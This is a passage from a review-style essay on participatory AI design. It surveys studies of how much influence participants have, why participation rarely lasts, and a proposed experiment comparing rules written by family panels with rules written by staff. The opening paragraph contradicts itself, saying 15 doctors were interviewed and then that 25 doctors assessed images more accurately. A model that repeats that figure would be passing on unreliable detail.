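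In the other study, researchers interviewed 15 primary care doctors about software for detecting melanoma and found that 25 doctors assessed images more accurately with its help than without it. This is good evidence about the software's quality, but testing whether the interviews improved it would require a comparison with a version designed without them.

Studies of ethics toolkits for AI developers have a similar limit. Sadek and colleagues also had their workshop participants brainstorm with two toolkits and answer surveys about them. The results show what participants thought of the toolkits, not whether anyone built a fairer system with one. Anthropic's public-input experiment went further by testing finished models.

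### Who decides during an AI project

Researchers surveying participatory AI have mostly studied how much participants could influence. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado et al., 2023) reviewed 80 papers that reported using participatory methods to design an AI system. It rated each project on a scale from consultation to ownership, like the one Suresh and colleagues used, and found that most projects only consulted participants.

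All 80 projects let participants influence the user interface, for example how the system explained its results. Only eight let them influence the model itself, such as which features it used or its decision threshold. Participants helped shape the system's purpose in eight projects. None let participants reject AI as the solution, since each had started as an AI project.

Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects. In 68 projects, participants expressed preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play, and 57 of those projects consulted them only once. Only 18 of the 80 papers described working with the same people more than once, so the family group would be unusual if it met a second time. Researchers chose to publish these projects and describe them as participatory, so ordinary AI development probably involves even less participation.

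Delgado and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who had worked on such projects. Many said they wanted to give participants more power but lacked the time or money, or had to meet management's targets. One, who worked on social welfare, said children had a stake in the system but no agency, because "by law they're not capable of making decisions". Organizers of the family group would have the same problem if they wanted teenagers to sign a binding agreement with the developer.

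Another interviewee admitted that "participatory" could mean two hours, but argued that two hours were better than nothing. Two hours may help if a participant mentions a danger the designers had missed, but they may be worse than nothing if a company later tells regulators that families helped design its product and nobody asks how they were involved.

*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) seems to contradict this. In its atlas of 131 participatory AI projects, people participated most often in formulating the problem, evaluating the system and governing it. But the atlas includes only projects with a documented way for participants to influence decisions, and excludes those that only tested a product on users. It therefore shows at which stages participants have influence when they have any, but not how often they have it. Both studies found that participants seldom help to develop the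 model. Mushkani also notes that the searches relied mainly on English and German sources, which may partly explain why so many of the projects are in Europe and North America.

The atlas builds on a collection of 95 projects from *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, Magana Arango and Shilton's systematic review of how participatory methods relate to trust. They ask both whether people trust AI systems and whether the systems deserve it. Participation can increase people's trust without making the system more trustworthy. A parent who hears that other parents helped write the family rule may trust the assistant more, although it makes just as many mistakes as before. This would leave the parent worse off, because they would be less likely to check its answers.

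Two position papers draw on cases and earlier literature rather than new measurements. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) concludes that experts usually still decide how to define the problem, whether to deploy the system and how to govern it afterwards. *The Right to AI* (2025) examines nine participatory initiatives and finds that many emphasized sharing knowledge more than sharing power. It adds that whether such projects can shift decisions away from developers "remains contested".

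### Participation after the researchers leave

In the ten projects that Clement and colleagues followed up, active user involvement generally ended when its organizers left. Siv Friis, who tested a participatory method at two Swedish workplaces, reported that the old organization of work returned "the minute most of the research projects stopped".

The projects depended heavily on the researchers, who initiated almost all of them and generally brought the funding. When Friis's project ended, her users lost the equipment they needed for prototyping. Users also tended to defer to the researchers. One told Friis that the researchers did what they thought was right, and asked, "who are we to dispute your decisions." In the family group, a teenager might say the same to an engineer, even if the group had hired the engineer.

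Some projects did have lasting effects. One at a Canadian university helped department secretaries take more control over how their work was computerized. After a later strike, the university started a training program modeled on the project, although it still needed one of the original organizers to keep it going. Local participation also continued in Norwegian projects that had made this a main goal, sometimes in ways the researchers had not expected. So most projects may have failed to last partly because few tried to. Clement and colleagues mainly blame resistance and inertia in the organizations, but they also acknowledge that the research had short-term aims.

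The projects may have had some lasting effects outside the workplaces. Researchers said their projects had contributed to technology agreements and led to union courses that ran for years. Gunilla Bradley, who had studied computer use at a Swedish insurance company, thought that projects like hers had helped change the law. Such effects would matter more than any single program, but researchers are poorly placed to judge how much their own work influenced a national law.

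A quarter of a century later, Bødker and Kyng (2018) found the same weakness in a field that had grown much larger. They complain that most participatory design now deals with small issues. Designers and users work together on products that the users like but that do not profoundly change what they do or can hope to achieve. Projects concentrate on the current workshop and pay little attention to what will remain after it ends. They also have low technological ambitions and tend to avoid conflict.

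Bødker and Kyng add that users are often asked to participate too much and gain too little from it. Their example is a project in which users lost interest. The researcher who studied it looked for the cause in how designers set up and managed the process, but Bødker and Kyng suggest that the project's goals may not have mattered enough to the users. A developer could make the same mistake with teenagers by inviting them to five pleasant workshops on the tone of the assistant's replies when they want to discuss whether it should read their messages at all.

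This argument rests on the judgment of two pioneers of the field rather than a count of projects, and it sets a demanding standard. Small results can still be worth having. Kari Thoresen, one of the Norwegian researchers, helped a hospital department develop a personnel system that other departments still wanted a decade later. But a good personnel system does not show that participation changed who makes decisions, if that is its purpose.

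For AI, the records are often too poor to show which projects lasted. Mushkani found persistent gaps in information about when projects closed, so the atlas cannot show how many survived their first grant. The evidence on toolkits is slightly better. To choose toolkits for their workshops, Sadek and colleagues narrowed a large collection to 21 candidates for technical practitioners and looked for signs of recent use, such as mentions in practitioners' lists of resources. They found such signs for only six. Publishing a method does not ensure that people adopt it, though companies may use some of the other toolkits privately.

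### Comparing specifications written with and without participation

Anthropic's 2023 experiment comes close to a direct comparison. It trained a Public model on a constitution based on input from about a thousand Americans, and a Standard model on one written by the company. But it tested only one constitution of each kind, and another thousand Americans might have produced a different one. It also provides little evidence about deliberation, because the participants voted on statements without discussing them.

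A developer could test the effect of deliberation on the family rule by having 30 groups each write a version. Ten groups would be panels of parents, teenagers and specialists, ten would be staff teams working in the usual way, and ten would be staff teams with the same extra time and money as the panels but no outside participants. If the panels wrote better rules than the usual staff teams, comparing them with the third set would help show whether the improvement came from who wrote the rules or from the extra time and money. The organizers would randomly assign volunteers to the panels and employees to the staff teams.

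The developer would then give each rule to the same model as an instruction, which is much cheaper than training 30 models, and test all of them on the same conversations. People who had seen none of the rules would write those conversations. Each of the four outcomes needs its own measure:

| Outcome | Possible measure |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Parents and teenagers who wrote none of the rules rate the replies without knowing which rule produced them |
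| Quality | The share of replies that explain messages correctly and recognize signs of danger |
| Respect for the values | The share of replies that needlessly reveal a friend's secret, and interviews with teenagers whose parents use the assistant |
| A lasting say | Whether the panel still meets two years later, has its own money and can change the rule |

The number of groups matters more than the number of conversations. Suppose the measured failure rates of rules written under the same conditions have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With ten rules per condition, the standard error of the difference between two conditions is

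5 × √(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 2.2 points,

which gives a margin of error of a little under 5 points at 95 percent confidence. A real difference of 2 points would probably go unnoticed. Testing each rule on 10,000 conversations instead of 200 would help only a little, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between the groups. With one group in each condition, a researcher could not estimate those differences at all.

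The measures also involve value choices. If testers judged every reply by the panels' rules, the panels would almost certainly win. Outsiders could define what counts as a needless disclosure before anyone wrote a rule, but they would have to decide how much privacy a teenager deserves, which is what the groups disagree about. Scoring the replies by both a parents' standard and a teenagers' standard, and publishing both results, would be more honest. The experiment could then show which way of writing rules serves each group better, but not how to weigh one group against the other.

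Effects on families would be harder to measure than replies. Holmes and colleagues warn that evaluators can mistake the effects of a setting for those of a model. In their example of software that ranks job applicants, recruiters under pressure may pick whoever is at the top of the list, however good or bad the scores are. They recommend describing in advance how a system's behavior is supposed to lead to an outcome. For the family rule, the researchers might predict that parents who receive advice on starting a conversation will talk to their child more and search the phone less. They could then ask teenagers about both, and compare families using different rules over the same months so that they don't credit a rule with an improvement that was due to exams ending.

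People also behave differently when they know someone is watching. De Masi and colleagues cite a hospital study that recorded 3.75 hand-hygiene events per hour when clinicians were observed and 1.48 when they were not. Parents who know researchers will read their conversations may ask for less spying than they would in private. This would make every rule look safer than it is, though it would not bias the comparison between rules if it affected them all equally.

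Testing whether participants keep a lasting say would take the longest, because the developer would have to give some panels real power over the rule for years. Clement and colleagues called for long-term studies of this kind in 1992. An easier first step would be to trace the projects in Mushkani's atlas and ask the participants what changed and whether anyone has consulted them since, because they have less reason than the researchers to defend the work.
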